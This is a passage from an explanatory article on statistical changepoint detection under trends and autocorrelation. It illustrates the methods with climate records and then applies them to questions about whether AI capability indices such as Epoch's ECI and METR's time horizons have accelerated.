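# Changepoint detection under trend and autocorrelation, and what it means for finding shifts in AI evaluation data

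## Changepoints, trends and serial correlation

A changepoint is a time at which some property of a series of measurements changes, such as its average level or its rate of growth. Changepoint detection is the branch of statistics that looks for changepoints that were not recorded. The British statistician E. S. Page posed the problem in 1955, and economists, geneticists, oil drillers and climate scientists now face it. Weather stations are the standard example. Moving one by 100 yards can shift its temperatures by several degrees, according to Chance's *Changepoint Methods in Climatology*, and American stations average about six moves or gauge changes a century, many of them unknown to the people who later analyse the records. Analysts have to find the resulting jumps before they can tell whether a place has warmed.

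The arithmetic of changepoint detection is easy, but it is hard to decide what the series would have looked like without a changepoint. Lund, Beaulieu and colleagues (2023), in *Good Practices and Common Pitfalls in Climate Time Series Changepoint Techniques*, warn that allowing for a trend or for correlation can drastically change the conclusions. They give examples from temperature and sea-ice records, where whether a break is detected depends on the assumptions. People who track artificial intelligence face the same problem when they try to work out whether AI systems began to improve faster at some date, or whether a system already in use began to behave differently.

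### A series as trend, shift and noise

Lund and colleagues write a yearly series as a sum of parts:

Xₜ = β₀ + β₁t + δₜ + εₜ

Here Xₜ is the measurement at time t, β₀ the starting level, β₁ the steady growth per step, and εₜ the random error. The term δₜ is zero up to the changepoint and a constant Δ afterwards. This is a mean shift, in which the level jumps and stays at its new height. In a slope break, the growth rate β₁ changes, with or without a jump at the same time. The simplest assumption is that the errors are IID (independent and identically distributed), so a high error this year doesn't make one next year more or less likely. The alternative is autocorrelation, also called serial correlation, in which neighbouring errors resemble each other.

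Four made-up series of twelve points show the difficulty.

| Series | Steps 1 to 6 | Steps 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 10.3, 9.6, 10.1, 10.2, 9.7, 10.1 | 12.2, 12.8, 12.3, 12.1, 12.7, 12.3 |
| Slope break | 10.0, 9.4, 10.0, 10.3, 9.9, 10.4 | 10.7, 11.9, 12.0, 12.4, 13.6, 13.8 |
| Steady trend | 9.3, 9.0, 9.9, 10.4, 10.3, 11.1 | 11.2, 12.2, 12.1, 12.3, 13.3, 13.3 |
| Correlated noise | 9.8, 9.8, 10.5, 9.7, 9.9, 10.3 | 11.8, 12.6, 12.0, 12.7, 12.7, 12.6 |

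In the mean-shift series, the true level rises from 10 to 12.4 after step 6. The slope-break series grows by 0.12 a step until step 6 and by 0.6 a step from then on, a slope ratio (the later growth rate divided by the earlier) of 5. The steady trend rises by 0.4 a step throughout. These three series have the same independent noise added, apart from rounding differences. The correlated-noise series has no trend or shift. Its true level stays at 11.2, and each departure from that level is 0.8 times the previous departure plus a new random draw. High draws at steps 7 and 8 lifted the series above 11.2, and the carryover from earlier departures kept it there.

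All four series average exactly 10.0 over the first six steps and 12.4 over the last six. With a longer record, a reader could tell them apart without any statistics. By step 100, the steady trend would be near 49 and the slope-break series near 67, the shifted series would still be at 12.4, and the correlated noise would have crossed its average many times. With only twelve points, a reader who did not know how the numbers were generated could make a reasonable case for nearly any label on any row.

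### The tests

CUSUM, for cumulative sum, is the oldest of the usual statistics. For a candidate changepoint k in a series of n points,

CUSUM(k) = (1 / (σ̂√n)) × ((X₁ + … + Xₖ) − (k/n)(X₁ + … + Xₙ))

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the whole series. It compares the running total after k steps with the total that a constant average would have produced by then. The analyst computes it for every k, takes the largest absolute value as the test statistic, and takes the k where it occurs as the estimated date. For a long series with IID errors and no changepoint, that maximum exceeds 1.36 only 5% of the time.

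SCUSUM adds up the squares over all candidate dates:

SCUSUM = (1/n) × (CUSUM(1)² + … + CUSUM(n)²)

SCUSUM therefore measures how far the running totals stray over the whole record, while CUSUM uses only the largest deviation. Its 5% threshold is 0.461. (Lund and colleagues print the formula without the 1/n that this threshold requires.) In *A Comparison of Single and Multiple Changepoint Techniques for Time Series Data*, Shi, Gallagher and colleagues compared the main single-changepoint tests on simulated series, and SCUSUM, applied after a correction for correlation, performed best.

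Both statistics assume that the series is flat apart from the possible jump. For a series that grows, the natural tool is the sup-F test, also called a Chow scan. At each candidate date k the analyst fits one straight line to everything, then two separate lines to the points before and after k, and computes

F(k) = ((SSE₁ − SSE₂) / 2) / (SSE₂ / (n − 4))

SSE₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and SSE₂ is the sum around the pair. F compares the reduction in error from adding the second line with the error that remains. The sup-F statistic is the largest F over all candidate dates. *Single Changepoint Procedures* (Lund and Shi, 2025) gives its 5% significance threshold as about 7.0 when the search excludes the first and last 5% of the record.

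Applied to the made-up series, the three statistics give:

| Series | Largest CUSUM | SCUSUM | Sup-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 1.62 | 0.89 | 22.2 |
| Slope break | 1.49 | 1.01 | 12.3 |
| Steady trend | 1.42 | 1.08 | 1.9 |
| Correlated noise | 1.60 | 0.98 | 11.0 |
| 5% threshold | 1.36 | 0.46 | 7.0 |

The thresholds come from theory for long series, so with only twelve points the table is just an illustration. CUSUM and SCUSUM flag every row. For the steady trend, they correctly detect that the average changed, but it changed gradually rather than at a particular moment. Sup-F does not flag the steady trend, because one line already fits it, but it does flag the correlated noise, where nothing changed. It also puts the slope break at step 4, two steps early, which shows that estimated dates in a short series can be unreliable.

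An analyst who suspects a trend can subtract a fitted line and run CUSUM on the residuals, with a lower threshold of 0.90. The statistic then falls to 0.29 for the series with a steady trend, but it also falls to 0.72 for the series with a mean shift. The test misses this clearly visible shift because the fitted line has absorbed most of it. Fitting a trend when there is none therefore reduces the test's power to detect a real shift.

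The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, is a score for comparing whole descriptions of a series. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection*, give it as

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

where L is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted model gives to the observed data, and p counts the parameters the analyst had to estimate. It compares models by fit after charging log n for each parameter, and the lowest score wins. A changepoint costs two parameters, one for its size and one for its date. On the steady-trend series a straight line beats the best-fitting mean shift by 26 points, and on the mean-shift series the shift beats the line by 20. Both verdicts are right, and neither is close: Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2022), in *Changepoint Detection*, use a conversion under which a gap of 10 points means odds of about 150 to 1, provided the models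 started out equally likely.

BIC also selects a false shift in the correlated noise. It scores a mean shift with independent noise about 15 points better than a constant level with correlated noise. In a record this short, an unlucky run can give the wrong model the better score under any scoring rule. BIC compares only the models the analyst includes, so it can't show that a trend fits better if the analyst leaves trends out.

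### Dates named beforehand and dates found by searching

The threshold also depends on how the analyst arrived at the date. Suppose a station's log records that the thermometer was moved in 1962. The analyst then makes only one comparison, between the average before 1962 and the average after. The standard statistic Z divides the difference by its standard error, and if there was no real shift, Z falls beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time by chance.

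Suppose there is no log, and the analyst tries every year and keeps the one with the strongest result. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparisons at neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so they are far from independent and the true inflation is smaller, though still large. Lund and Shi put the 5% threshold for the largest Z at about 3.1 when the search skips the first and last 5% of the series. For the two-line comparison, the threshold rises from about 3.0 at a fixed date to the 7.0 given above. A Z of 2.5 is therefore fairly good evidence of a break at a date named beforehand, but very little evidence of one at a date found by searching.

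"Beforehand" has to mean before looking at these data. An analyst who plots the series, notices a kink and then tests for a break there has searched for the date by eye rather than with code, and still needs the higher threshold. This mistake is easy to make, even in published work. Lund and colleagues cite a 1995 climate method, by Easterling and Peterson, that ignored the randomness of the chosen date.

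Even the correct large-sample threshold can be too lenient when the sample is small. In his lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012), the economist Bruce Hansen searched for a break in a seven-parameter model of quarterly US output growth from 1960 to 2011. The test statistic was 27, just past the 1% threshold from large-sample theory. Hansen then simulated many series of the same length, about 200 observations, with no break, to see how large the statistic gets by chance. The p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.106. The date of the break was also uncertain. One standard method gave a 90% interval of 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011.

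Hansen also repeats the usual advice not to look for breaks in the first and last 15% of the record, because a line fitted to only two or three points is unreliable. These tests therefore have little power to detect a break near the end of the record, which is where the break would be if growth had *just* sped up.

### What serial correlation does to an average

The standard model of correlated noise is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

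εₜ = φεₜ₋₁ + Zₜ

Each error is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a new independent term Zₜ. Setting φ = 0 gives IID noise, while φ = 0.8 gives the runs in the last made-up series. The correlation between errors h steps apart is φʰ, so for φ = 0.4 it is 0.4 at one step, 0.16 at two, 0.064 at three, and close to zero after that.

Changepoint tests compare averages, so what counts is how much the average of n such errors varies. If the errors were independent, each with variance γ, their average would have variance γ/n. Correlation adds a contribution from every pair, because two errors on the same side of zero reinforce each other where independent ones would tend to cancel. Collecting the pairs by their distance apart gives

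Var(average) = (γ/n) × (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − h/n)φʰ), with h running from 1 to n − 1.

When n is large, h/n is negligible wherever φʰ is not, and the sum becomes the geometric series φ + φ² + φ³ + …, which equals φ/(1 − φ). The factor in the outer brackets is then

1 + 2φ/(1 − φ) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

For φ = 0.4 this is 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3. The variance of a long series' average is therefore about 2.3 times what the IID formula gives, and the IID standard error is about 1.5 times too small. The effective number of independent observations is n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ), so 100 measurements with φ = 0.4 estimate the average about as precisely as 43 independent ones. A test for a shift at a fixed date that ignores autocorrelation has a false alarm rate of about 20% instead of the nominal 5%.

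The factor grows quickly with φ. It is 1.7 at φ = 0.25, a level of correlation that Shi, Gallagher and colleagues note can already do harm, and 9 at φ = 0.8. In series as short as the made-up ones, the h/n terms matter and lower the factor at φ = 0.8 to 5.9. The twelve points are then worth about two independent observations, too few to announce a break with confidence.

Autocorrelation can also make a change in slope look significant when it is not. Grantham and colleagues describe a supposed surge in global warming around 2015, when the rate appears to rise from about 0.015 to 0.021 °C a year. Once the model accounts for autocorrelation, with φ estimated at about 0.53, the evidence for any surge after the 1970s is no longer significant, and the surge would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. Warming may still have accelerated modestly, but we cannot yet distinguish that from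 a run of warm years.

The usual remedy is prewhitening. The analyst estimates φ assuming there is no changepoint, predicts each value from the one before, and runs the ordinary test on the prediction errors, which should be close to independent. Shi, Gallagher and colleagues simulated series of 1,000 points and found that only SCUSUM on prediction errors kept its false-alarm rate near 5% at every φ they tried.

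With few points, prewhitening can erase real shifts along with false ones. A mean shift puts the early and late values on opposite sides of the overall average, so neighbouring values resemble each other even when the noise is independent. The correlation between successive values is 0.76 in both the made-up mean-shift series, which has independent noise, and the correlated-noise series. After prewhitening, the largest CUSUM is about 1.1 for both, below the 1.36 threshold, so the test detects neither the real shift nor the false one. Unmodelled shifts and unmodelled correlation can be mistaken for each other, and telling them apart requires more data or knowledge from outside the series.

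### Two kinds of AI data

A release series plots the evaluation scores of successive AI models at their release dates. It has few, unevenly spaced points, each from a different model. A monitoring log contains regular measurements of one deployed system, such as the share of requests it refuses each hour. It has many evenly spaced points, and in that respect it is much closer to a temperature record.

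Most of the release series used in arguments about the pace of AI come from two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is calculated by fitting the curve 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))) to the scores of many models on many benchmarks. D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is its steepness, and C is a model's capability, which is the model's ECI value. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is calculated from a curve relating a model's success on each task to the logarithm of the time skilled people need for it. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

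ECI can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets out the original time horizon calculation, which counts each attempt at a task as a success or a failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and 26 is a very small number of points for a changepoint search.

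Release series also rise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind ECI, found that the frontier (the best score any model had reached so far) rose by about 0.55 units a year, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are roughly one unit apart. By definition, the frontier cannot fall. A plain mean-shift test will eventually report a changepoint in such a series even if the slope never changes, as it did for the steady trend above, so it is more useful to test for a change in slope. Autocorrelation is also harder to measure here than in a yearly record. The AR(1) model assumes equal time steps, but releases may come a week or six months apart, and the meaning of φ depends on that gap.

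A monitoring log avoids most of these problems. Hourly measurements over 30 days give 720 points, equivalent to about 309 independent ones even at φ = 0.4, which is enough to estimate φ properly and still have power to detect a shift. However, new data keep arriving, so the test has to be repeated. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) separates retrospective methods, which search a finished series, from sequential ones, which analyse a stream in real time. CUSUM, SCUSUM and sup-F, as defined above, are retrospective. An operator who reruns one of them every morning at the 5% level risks a false alarm each day, so the threshold in a sequential procedure has to account for all the repeated tests.

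## The climate review: how breaks vanish and reappear

Lund and colleagues illustrate their warnings with real records, mainly the Central England temperature series, which goes back to 1659 and covers a rough triangle between Lancashire, London and Bristol. They tested the yearly averages from 1900 to 2020 for a single changepoint three times, under different assumptions each time.

The first test assumed a flat level and IID errors. The CUSUM was largest in 1988, and SCUSUM was 3.577, against a threshold of 0.461. If nothing had changed and the errors were independent, a value that high would occur less than once in a million trials.

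The errors were not independent, though. Successive values in the raw series had a correlation of 0.425, so the authors prewhitened the series and ran SCUSUM again on the prediction errors. This gave 0.180, and the shift disappeared. When they added a linear trend, estimated at 0.009 °C a year, the shift reappeared.

| Assumptions | Statistic | Value | 5% threshold | p-value | Shift in 1988? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
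| Flat level, IID errors | SCUSUM | 3.577 | 0.461 | about 0.000001 or less | Yes |
| Flat level, AR(1) errors | SCUSUM | 0.180 | 0.461 | 0.31 | No |
| Linear trend, AR(1) errors | Largest CUSUM | 0.929 | 0.903 | 0.04 | Yes |

The more cautious model in the last row restores a break because a trend and autocorrelation can account for the same pattern in the data. An unmodelled trend inflates the estimate of φ, just as an unmodelled shift does. Adding a trend to the model lowers the estimate from 0.425 to 0.194, which makes the correction for autocorrelation milder. The last row also uses a different statistic, because the authors knew of no version of SCUSUM for series with trends. They prefer the model in that row because it allows for both trend and autocorrelation.

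### Checking the arithmetic

The middle row is a problem, because the printed 0.180 does not follow from the printed φ. The effect of prewhitening on SCUSUM is easy to work out. Each prediction error is

Yₜ = (Xₜ − X̄) − φ(Xₜ₋₁ − X̄)

where X̄ is the average of the whole series. Adding up the first k of these gives (1 − φ) times the running sum of the original deviations, plus φ times the last deviation. That leftover term is small in a long record. The variance of the prediction errors is 1 − φ² times the variance of the original series. CUSUM therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − φ)/√(1 − φ²), and SCUSUM, which adds up squares, shrinks by the square of that:

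(1 − φ)² / (1 − φ²) = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

This factor is the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor from the previous section. For φ = 0.425 it is 0.575/1.425, or about 0.40, which reduces 3.577 to about 1.44. The leftover terms might change that by 0.1 or 0.2. On these numbers the shift is still clearly significant after the correction, because the result is three times the threshold and above 1.168, which Lund and Shi give as the 99.9% point for SCUSUM.

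Reducing the SCUSUM statistic from 3.577 to 0.180 would take a φ of about 0.90, and reducing it to just below the threshold would take about 0.77. The review gives no estimate of φ close to either value for this series. Its other estimate for a flat-level model, made after allowing for the 1988 shift, is 0.252, which would leave SCUSUM at about 2.1. A misprinted digit is also unlikely to explain the 0.180, because the p-value of 0.31 is about right for that statistic.

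Lund and colleagues do not explain the gap in the review, and Lancaster University's record of the paper, last modified in December 2025, lists no correction. Their R code is in a public repository named in the paper, so rerunning the analysis would be the obvious way to settle the matter. Autocorrelation can create false breaks, but until someone explains the number, the disappearance of breaks in the middle row should carry little weight as evidence of this.

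The result in the last row is fragile in a different way. Its statistic exceeds the threshold of 0.903 by only 0.026. By the same arithmetic, the value before prewhitening would have been about 1.13, and a φ of 0.23 instead of 0.194 would have pushed the corrected value below the threshold. That difference of 0.036 is well within the standard error of about 0.09 for a φ estimated from 121 years. However, the paper's closing discussion describes the series as having little autocorrelation and gives φ as 0.055, presumably after removing both the trend and the shift. With that value, the statistic would be about 1.07 and the p-value around 0.01. The evidence for a jump on top of a steady trend is therefore marginal to fairly good, depending on which published φ one uses.

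### Other analyses of the same record

Other analyses of Central England temperatures that allow for autocorrelation do find a change in the late 1980s. Cho and Fryzlewicz (2020), in *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence*, searched the years 1878 to 2019 and found mean shifts in 1892 and 1988. Both of the rival methods they ran for comparison also found a change in 1987 or 1988. These results fit the arithmetic above better than they fit the printed 0.180. They are not conclusive, because Lund and colleagues warn that Cho and Fryzlewicz's method tends to find too many changepoints in simulations.

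Much of the autocorrelation in the raw series also seems to come from the shifts. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for multiple change points based on moving sum procedures* (2021) covers the same 142 years and reports little autocorrelation after subtracting the shifts of 1892 and 1988.

None of this establishes that the temperature *jumped*. A method that describes a record as flat stretches separated by jumps will report jumps, whatever shape the change really had. Shi and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the review, compared a wider set of models on the full series, with either mean shifts or trend shifts and either independent or correlated errors. They preferred the model with trend shifts and independent errors, which places the changepoint in the late 1980s, with faster warming afterward.

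The date is uncertain as well. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) analyzes the full record and puts an increase in slope at 1970, with a confidence interval that reaches back about a hundred years. A different search procedure in the same paper gave evidence for a change in either 1890 or 1983, with no compelling reason to choose between them.

These analysts all agree that the record is not flat, and most find that something changed in the second half of the twentieth century. They disagree about whether the level or the slope changed, and their dates for the change differ by decades.

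### How a trend turns into a staircase

The review's sea-ice example illustrates the point about trends much better and has none of these arithmetic problems. The series is the area of the Arctic Ocean covered by ice each September from 1979 to 2021. Other researchers had used it in 2016 as evidence of an abrupt change in 1989. Lund and colleagues searched it for any number of mean shifts, allowing for AR(1) errors but no trend, and found four. All four disappeared when they added a linear trend to the model.

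Suppose a series falls steadily and the analyst can describe it only with flat levels. One level for the whole record fits badly, because the early values lie far above it and the late ones far below. Two levels fit better, and each added level brings the fit closer to the slope. If the steps are equal, the squared error due to the trend is inversely proportional to the square of the number of levels. Two levels leave a quarter of that error and five leave a twenty-fifth, so four mean shifts account for 96% of the variation in a perfectly straight decline. The remaining error soon becomes too small to detect among ordinary year-to-year variation, and the search stops.

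BIC doesn't prevent this, because each step improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. The comparison changes once the analyst also considers a straight line, because four shifts need eight parameters and the line needs only one. With 43 years of data, the penalty per parameter is log 43, or about 3.8 points. The four-shift model's total penalty is therefore about 26 points larger, so it has to fit the data much better than the line to get a better score.

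With a single-changepoint test, the same mistake produces one step. For a steady slope b, the running total at step k differs from what a constant average would have produced by bk(n − k)/2 in absolute value. This difference is largest at k = n/2, so the test reports a shift in the middle of the record. As a rough check, if a reported break is near the centre of a rising series, an unmodelled trend is the first thing to suspect. The Central England shift passes this check because it is dated to 1988, and the midpoint of the 1900 to 2020 record is 1960. It still may not be a jump, since a slope that steepened late in the record would also produce a late date.

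The review prefers the trend model for the sea ice partly because it is more physically plausible. It does not formally compare the two models, and refers readers to Shi and colleagues for how to do so. After the trend is fitted, φ is only 0.05, so autocorrelation has very little effect in this example. The difference between finding four breaks and finding none came entirely from whether the model included a slope.

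### Searching for several breaks

Longer records may contain several real changes, so the way an analyst searches for them also matters. In binary segmentation, the oldest approach, the analyst looks for one changepoint in the whole record, splits the record there, and repeats the search on each part until no more breaks are found. This is quick and easy to program, but every search assumes at most one change, even the first, when the record may contain several.

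Lund and colleagues tested binary segmentation on 1,000 simulated series of 500 points. Each series had three changepoints, where the level went up by one unit, back down and up again, and the noise was the same size as the shifts. Comparing the first half of such a series with the second shows no shift, because both halves have the same average. Binary segmentation found the right number of changepoints in 72.4% of the series and fewer than two in 25.9%. Minimising BIC over all the changepoints at once gave the right number in 92.3%.

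Temperature records from Atlanta's airport for 1879 to 2013 seem to show the same pattern. Binary segmentation found one changepoint, in the early 1980s, while BIC found three, in the 1920s, 1960s and 1980s, with temperatures shifting up, down and up again. The review concludes that binary segmentation missed two changepoints. The simulation makes this plausible, but nobody knows the true number of shifts in Atlanta, so only the simulation can show which method is better.

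The better method takes more computation, because a series of N points has 2ᴺ⁻¹ possible sets of changepoints, far too many to try one by one even for a century of yearly data. The review used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates so far. It isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, but it estimates the autocorrelation φ afresh for each candidate set of changepoints, with those shifts in the model, so real shifts don't inflate the estimate as they do in ordinary prewhitening.

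### The five pitfalls

The review sorts the mistakes behind these examples into five pitfalls and gives a remedy for each.

| Pitfall | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Using the threshold for a known date after searching for the date | Use thresholds for the maximum over all dates, or SCUSUM with its own thresholds |
| Ignoring positive autocorrelation | Prewhiten before testing for a single changepoint |
| Running a single-changepoint test without allowing for a trend or seasons | Put every plausible feature of the average into the model |
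| Using binary segmentation to find several changepoints | Minimise a penalised score, such as BIC, over the whole set |
| Searching for several mean shifts without allowing for a trend or seasons | Include the trend and the seasonal cycle in the search |

The review lists work by Rodionov from 2004 and by Wang and co-authors from 2007 as using the wrong threshold, along with Easterling and Peterson's method, and says the list is not exhaustive. The right threshold depends both on whether the analyst searched for the date of the break and on whether they first removed a trend. A wrong threshold can hide a change as well as produce a false one. In the last Central England test, an analyst who used the CUSUM threshold for a flat series would have compared 0.929 with 1.358 and reported no break.

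Seasons cause the same problem as trends, but more severely. At Mott, in North Dakota, the average temperature runs from below −10 °C in January to above 20 °C in July. The authors added an artificial shift of 2 °C to the station's record, and it was hard to see until they subtracted the seasonal cycle. A search that ignores the cycle may fit the seasonal swings with several changepoints a year.

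The general advice is to include a feature in the model if its presence is in doubt, then use statistical methods to decide whether to keep it. This is sensible for a century of temperatures, but it assumes that the data contain enough information to decide. The disagreements over Central England suggest that even a long record may not. A short record will contain less information, so the conclusion will depend more on which models the analyst chooses to consider.

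### The dispute over a warming surge

The argument over whether global warming has recently sped up is a better test of these methods than any single station's record, because several groups have analysed almost the same data and reached different conclusions. It is also closer to the question people ask about AI, because everyone agrees that the series is rising but disagrees about whether the slope has changed near the end.

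Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, examined four records of global average temperature, three beginning in 1850 and one in 1880, all ending in 2023. They fitted straight lines with slope breaks, both with and without jumps between the lines. In every record they found a large change around the 1960s or 1970s, when the warming rate rose from a few thousandths of a degree a year to nearly 0.02, and no change after that. The earlier break is easy to detect. When Lund and Shi ran a sup-F test on one of these records, they got 175 against a threshold of about 7.

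To show the effect of autocorrelation, Beaulieu and colleagues also fitted a model with independent errors to the HadCRUT record, a British dataset. It gave extra breaks in 2000 and 2012, the second an acceleration. They then tested the residuals and found strong autocorrelation (p < 0.00001), so the assumption of independence was false. This check makes their demonstration more convincing than the Central England one. Assuming independent errors doesn't always produce a surge, though. Lund and Shi applied tests built for independent errors to the years 1970 to 2023 of another record and found nothing significant.

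A failure to detect a change means little unless the test could have detected it. Beaulieu and colleagues therefore calculated how large a surge in warming would have to be for their test to detect it. In the HadCRUT data from 1970 onwards, splitting the record at 2012 gives the largest difference in slope. The rate is 0.019 °C a year before 2012 and 0.029 °C a year afterwards, about 1.5 times as fast. The later rate would have had to reach 0.039 °C a year, more than double the earlier one, for the difference to be significant. So warming might have sped up by half without the test being able to confirm it.

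A recent surge is hard to detect because a slope takes many years to estimate precisely. With independent errors of variance σ², a slope fitted to m yearly points has variance of about 12σ²/m³. Doubling the number of years makes the standard error almost three times smaller, but a segment of nine or ten years gives a very poor estimate. A surge that began in 2015 would have needed a 133% increase in slope to be detectable in 2024. One that began in 2010 would have needed an 84% increase, or 58% with data to 2030 and 39% with data to 2040.

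Waiting for more data helps much less if the early segment is the short one. For a surge beginning in 1990, the threshold is 67% with data to 2024 and still 55% with data to 2040. This is because the comparison depends on the 20 years from 1970 to 1990, which later data can't lengthen.

Beaulieu and Killick (2025), in *Changing Climate, Changing Data*, reported that the result still held after they added data for 2024. They also complained that people on social media had used the paper to support claims it did not make. The paper does not show that warming stayed at the same pace. It states that a change may have occurred but been too small or too recent to detect, and it reports that 2023 was far warmer than its model predicted.

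Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reached the opposite conclusion in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026). They first estimated and subtracted the effect on each year's temperature of El Niño (the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. Then they applied three statistical methods to the adjusted series, including the changepoint method that Beaulieu's team had used, and all three showed a significant acceleration. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, Foster thinks climate scientists already agreed that the rate had risen, but "we couldn't prove that statistically".

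The two results are compatible. Subtracting El Niño makes the noise smaller, and it should also make it less correlated, since a warm or cool phase can affect more than one year. The smallest detectable change is proportional to the noise's standard deviation times √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)). If, to use made-up figures, the adjustment cut the standard deviation by 30% and reduced φ from 0.5 to 0.2, the smallest detectable change would halve. In the HadCRUT example, the rate needed after 2012 would then fall from 0.039 to about 0.029, which is the rate actually estimated. Beaulieu and colleagues had written that including El Niño would allow earlier detection.

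The dispute is therefore about the subtraction. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer*, considers Foster and Rahmstorf's methods generally sound but points out that nobody can observe the natural influences separately, so Foster and Rahmstorf had to estimate them. Some natural variation remains in the adjusted series, but their significance tests treat the adjustment as exact. That makes the p-values too low, though Lenssen doesn't say by how much. Lenssen agrees that no acceleration is detectable in the unadjusted record.

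This objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the result. Foster and Rahmstorf made similar adjustments in 2011 and found no acceleration, so the procedure doesn't produce one automatically. Climate models also support an acceleration. In the simulations Lenssen compared, the average trend rose from 0.18 °C a decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C a decade in 2013–2025. The ranges of trends for the two periods overlapped, which again suggests that a real acceleration of this size would be hard to detect in the one record we have.

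Evidence from outside the temperature series could help in two ways. First, it could provide a more direct measure of the cause. An expert responding to Beaulieu's paper through the Science Media Centre argued that satellites and ocean instruments already show the Earth's heating rate rising, with less year-to-year fluctuation than surface temperatures have. Second, it could supply a date in advance, so that the test no longer needs the higher threshold required when the date is found by searching the data. James Hansen and co-authors gave a possible date when they predicted faster warming after 2010 as the air lost some of its cooling pollution. However, they published that prediction in 2023, when most of the relevant temperatures were already known, so only the very few years since then can test a date named beforehand.

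Robert Lund, who co-wrote both the 2023 review and the 2024 paper, remained unconvinced after Foster and Rahmstorf's result came out. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that he accepts the evidence for warming but is less sure that it has accelerated. That is reasonable given the unadjusted data, but the adjusted series, the climate models and the heat measurements all lean towards an acceleration, and it seems more likely than not that one has begun. How confident we can be depends mostly on the results of repeating Foster and Rahmstorf's tests with the uncertainty of the adjustment included, which they did not do.

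## The case that AI progress has changed pace

The case that AI progress has accelerated has some advantages over the case for a surge in warming. Capability scores grow quickly compared with their scatter, and an acceleration would have a plausible cause. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Around the same time, developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for successful attempts at a task.

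### A bend in the capability index

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that growth in the ECI frontier had nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Its analysts started with 149 models released since December 2021 and kept the 17 that set a new record when they appeared. They then fitted a line with one bend:

ECI = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until the date τ, so the index grows at rate b before τ and at rate b + c after it. The two parts meet at τ, so the level can't jump there. The analysts tried 5,000 values of τ, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the dates, and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope after that date was 1.85 times the slope before it.

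The bend scores 3.4 points better than a straight line on BIC, even with its two extra parameters, which means odds of nearly 6 to 1 in its favour. This is decent evidence, but far weaker than the gaps of 20 points or more in the made-up series. The bend removes about 42% of the squared error, which gives an F statistic of about 10 for the added slope. If somebody had named April 2024 in advance, the p-value would be about 0.007. A rough correction for the search raises it to about 0.04, still assuming independent errors.

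Epoch also used a bootstrap to estimate uncertainty, drawing 2,000 random samples of 17 models from the original 17, with repeats allowed. The bend beat the straight line on BIC in about 80% of the samples. That figure is probably too favourable to the bend, because each sample contains only about 11 different models on average and BIC counts the repeats as new evidence. The 90% interval for the slope ratio is more informative. It runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the speed-up could be anything from modest to a tripling.

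The early data are the weakest part of this analysis. Only six of the 17 record-setters came out before the bend, and between March 2022 and February 2024 GPT-4 was the only new leader. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. However, the oldest scores seem to make the acceleration look smaller, because the frontier rose from 104 to 119 in just over three months at the start of the record, which steepens the early line. A line through the four record-holders from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo rises by only about 4 points a year. Epoch found that leaving out pre-2023 models did not change its conclusions much.

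Data from 17 models are enough to detect a change in slope, while 50 years of temperatures barely are, because the AI data have less noise relative to their trend. The record-setting models scatter by about 3 points around the bent line, and even the slower growth rate adds 8 points a year. Global warming adds about 0.02 °C a year, while a typical year departs from the trend by roughly 0.1 °C. A doubling of the slope can therefore be detected much sooner in the AI data.

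METR's time horizon also seems to have accelerated in 2024. Epoch's analysts estimated that its growth sped up by 40% in October of that year. METR had already suggested in its original paper that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a 75% speed-up.

### Predicting later models

A model with more parameters can nearly always fit existing data better, so a close fit is weak evidence for a bend. BIC penalizes extra parameters to correct for this, but the right penalty is uncertain when there are few points. A more direct test is to fit each model to only the earlier data and see which one better predicts the later data.

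Two of the made-up series from the first section show how this works. Suppose an analyst sees only steps 1 to 9 and fits either one line, or two lines with at least three points each and the break in the best place.

| Series | Model | Squared error, steps 1 to 9 | Typical error, steps 10 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | One line | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Steady trend | Two lines | 0.55 | 0.38 |
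| Slope break | One line | 1.55 | 1.13 |
| Slope break | Two lines | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Two lines fit both series better than one, but extra parameters improve prediction only if they describe something that continues. On the steady trend, the second line partly fits the noise and predicts the last three points worse than a single line does. On the series with a real break, the single line misses by more than four times as much as the two lines do.

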